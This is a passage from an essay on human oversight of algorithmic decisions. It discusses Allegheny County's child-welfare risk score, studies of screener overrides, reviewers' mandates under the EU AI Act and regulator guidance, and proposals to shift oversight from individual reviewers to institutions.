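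Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a score in 2016 to help its child abuse hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. Like the score in Douglas County, it mainly reflects the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The county wants to prevent harm to children, but removal is an imperfect measure of harm, because officials and courts miss some harm and sometimes remove children who were safe. When the score is high enough, the default is to investigate, and hotline staff need a supervisor's approval to override it.

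*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a technical fault that caused the tool to show the wrong score for some reports. The correct scores could later be calculated. Screeners had changed their behaviour when the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, which probably made some of the scores look implausible.

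These overrides are fully consistent with the argument for deference, because the screeners were correcting facts. The study is a problem only for an organisation that treats every override as disobedience, since a manager who enforced the displayed scores would have been enforcing a software fault. It is also good evidence that reviewers can catch errors when they have information of their own, although the fault made a convenient test, and subtler errors in a model may be harder to catch.

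A second study of the county's screeners, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), is harder to interpret. Cheng, Stapleton, Kawakami and colleagues analysed four years of decisions and interviewed the staff. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The screeners said they had considered the family's whole situation and adjusted for what the algorithm could not take into account. The effect on accuracy was less clear.

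Suppose the algorithm would have investigated 60 of every 100 reports about Black children and 40 of every 100 about white children, while the screeners investigated 54 and 45. There are two ways to explain the change:

- The algorithm overrated the risk to some Black children, perhaps because poorer families use more public services and so leave longer records. The screeners recognised this and dropped six reports that did not need investigating. They were correcting facts.
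- The screeners thought that the two rates should be closer, whatever the risk. They were pursuing a goal, and it matters whether the county shared it.

The outcomes would help to distinguish the two. If the six dropped reports led to less harm than the five added ones, the screeners had the better estimate of risk. But if the researchers measured harm by later removals, they would rely on the proxy that the screeners distrusted.

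Reviewers do not always use this freedom so well. The recruiters and lenders in the European experiment used theirs to bring back some of the discrimination that a fairer algorithm had removed. A flawed proxy is a good reason to let reviewers depart from a recommendation, and also a reason to check their decisions when they do.

### Duties that do not come from the employer

Some reviewers have a mandate that their organisation did not give them and cannot take away. Germany's constitution makes judges independent and subject only to the law. The German Medical Association's model professional code forbids doctors to take instructions on medical decisions from people who are not doctors. A hospital that told its oncologists to follow its software even when they disagreed with it would be asking them to break the rules of their profession.

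Organisations sometimes create such a mandate themselves. Virginia left the final sentence to its judges, so a judge who refused to divert an offender was using a power the state had given her. The contract claims against UnitedHealth rest on a similar idea, since patients who were told physicians would decide could reasonably expect the physicians to use their own judgement.

A mandate like this also has limits. A judge's independence protects her application of the law, but it should not protect decisions she makes because she is worried about re-election. A radiologist who orders another scan only because a jury might side with the AI is protecting herself, even if she calls it clinical judgement.

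Caseworkers, inspectors and loan officers rarely have professional duties as strong as these, so the argument for deference is stronger for them. The laws on automated decisions still give them some standing. The EU's AI Act protects their power to disregard a high-risk system's output, but it does not require them to be independent of their employer, and Article 26 leaves the employer free to organise its own staff. Corrêa and colleagues point out that oversight under the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Once the rules apply, a loan officer who overrides a high-risk system because it discriminates against women will be serving that purpose, even if the discrimination is profitable, but the Act will not help a caseworker who overrides one because she disagrees with the government's training policy.

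The EDPS goes further on independence, although its paper offers practical advice, not legal interpretation. It warns against assuming that reviewers have real authority just because a procedure grants it, since they may be afraid to override a recommendation in case it later turns out to be right. It says staff should be able to intervene without fearing open or unspoken consequences from their employer. A target of staying within 1% of a prediction, backed by the threat of dismissal, would clearly fail this standard.

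The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, takes a similar view of reviewers' authority in its guidance on AI, first published in 2020. It says reviewers must have real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and should consider factors beyond its output. Parliament changed the underlying rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so organisations should check the current version of the guidance.

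These standards protect a reviewer's power to reject an algorithm's output, and the AI Act adds a short list of purposes for which she should use that power. None of them gives her a general right to pursue her own idea of a good outcome.

### Fitting to whose purpose?

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) make the reviewer's motives central to their account of oversight. The EDPS adopts their four conditions, which require a reviewer to be able to intervene in the system, have the information to understand its decisions, have the agency to override it, and have "fitting intentions".

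An organisation can arrange the first three with better software, clearer explanations and a manager who does not punish overrides. The fourth, fitting intentions, is about what the reviewer wants. The EDPS describes it as a commitment to address risks while considering the interests of everybody involved, including the people affected, and expects reviewers to work towards decisions that are fair, unbiased and respectful of fundamental rights. A loan officer whose only aim is to maximise the bank's profit does not meet this standard, even though that aim fits the bank's purpose.

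The question of whose goals should decide matters most when the reviewer and the organisation agree. The EDPS gives examples in which the system and the reviewer both produce unfair results, such as excessive insurance or loan costs, or wages that favour the company's profits over its workers. An organisation that measured only whether its reviewers' goals differed from its own would find no difference in these cases. The reviewers would not override the system, and the oversight would not protect the customers and workers it was meant to protect.

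Effective oversight, as Sterz and colleagues define it, may require a reviewer whose goals differ from her employer's. Organisations are unlikely to look for such people, and the recruiters and lenders whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company first. The EDPS blames organisational culture for this, and recommends clear roles, ethical training, and a say in system design for workers' representatives and affected communities. Training can teach a reviewer to notice discrimination, but she is unlikely to act on it if her bonus depends on ignoring it.

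"Fair" is also an imprecise instruction. In the bail example, the judge who released the 30 safest defendants from each age group thought it fair to give young and older people the same chance. Another judge might think it fair to release the 60 safest people, whatever their age. Both intend to be fair, but they would jail different people. Somebody has to choose between the two approaches, and if each reviewer chooses, the argument for deference applies as strongly as before.

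### From the reviewer to the institution

One response is to stop depending on what reviewers want. The EDPS describes a proposal by Laux (2023) to build distrust into oversight, just as democracies limit officials' power instead of assuming they mean well. Organisations would have to justify each system, rotate the people who oversee it, involve several people in decisions, define their powers narrowly, let those affected go to court, and publish how well the oversight works.

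Green wants to move the main responsibility from individuals to institutions. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, and ten concerned two contested kinds of American risk score, one of them Allegheny County's. He found that most research suggests people cannot reliably do the job the policies give them. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame for harm to junior staff. The screeners who caught Allegheny's wrong scores are an exception to his finding about ability, but they do not affect his point about blame.

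Under his proposal, an agency that wanted to use an algorithm for important decisions would first have to explain in writing why it was appropriate. The agency should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. If it planned to rely on a reviewer, it would need evidence that this form of review works. The public could then examine the explanation, and the agency could not start using the algorithm until it had democratic approval.

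Public review with a written explanation would strengthen two premises of the argument for deference. A caseworker has more reason to follow a goal that has been through public review than one that a manager set in a memo. The written explanation would also have to defend the proxy, so people could object to a score based on removals before anyone used it. The procedure would have to cover later changes as well as new systems. Otherwise, an agency could win approval for a balanced tool and then change it, as ICE did when it eliminated the recommendation to release.

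Institutions can fail in the same ways as individuals. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades after exams were cancelled, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that an external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. Public review can also make a tool useless. After hostile public testimony, Pennsylvania's sentencing commission removed so much from its risk score that judges saw no point in reading it.

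The main reply to Green is that someone must still decide each case. He accepts this, and rejects both abandoning human oversight and letting governments depend on automated judgements. After the public has approved an algorithm, caseworkers will still meet clients whose situations nobody foresaw, and may want something different for them from what the legislature wanted. Public approval gives caseworkers a better reason to defer, but following the approved goal could still produce a result that nobody who approved it would have wanted.

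An institution can at least decide in advance which reasons justify overriding the algorithm. An employment office might let caseworkers override it freely on matters of fact, such as language or health. It could build any widely held view about need into the system, as with the five reserved places, so that caseworkers do not have to act on it privately. A caseworker with another objection could put it in writing and pass the case to a colleague, so the office would have a record of how many staff disagree with the policy and why.

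That last option depends on the office treating objections as information rather than misconduct. If it punishes people who object openly, those who still object will do so quietly, by choosing "not suitable" from a menu or leaving out a debt, and the office will again have to guess their motives from the data.
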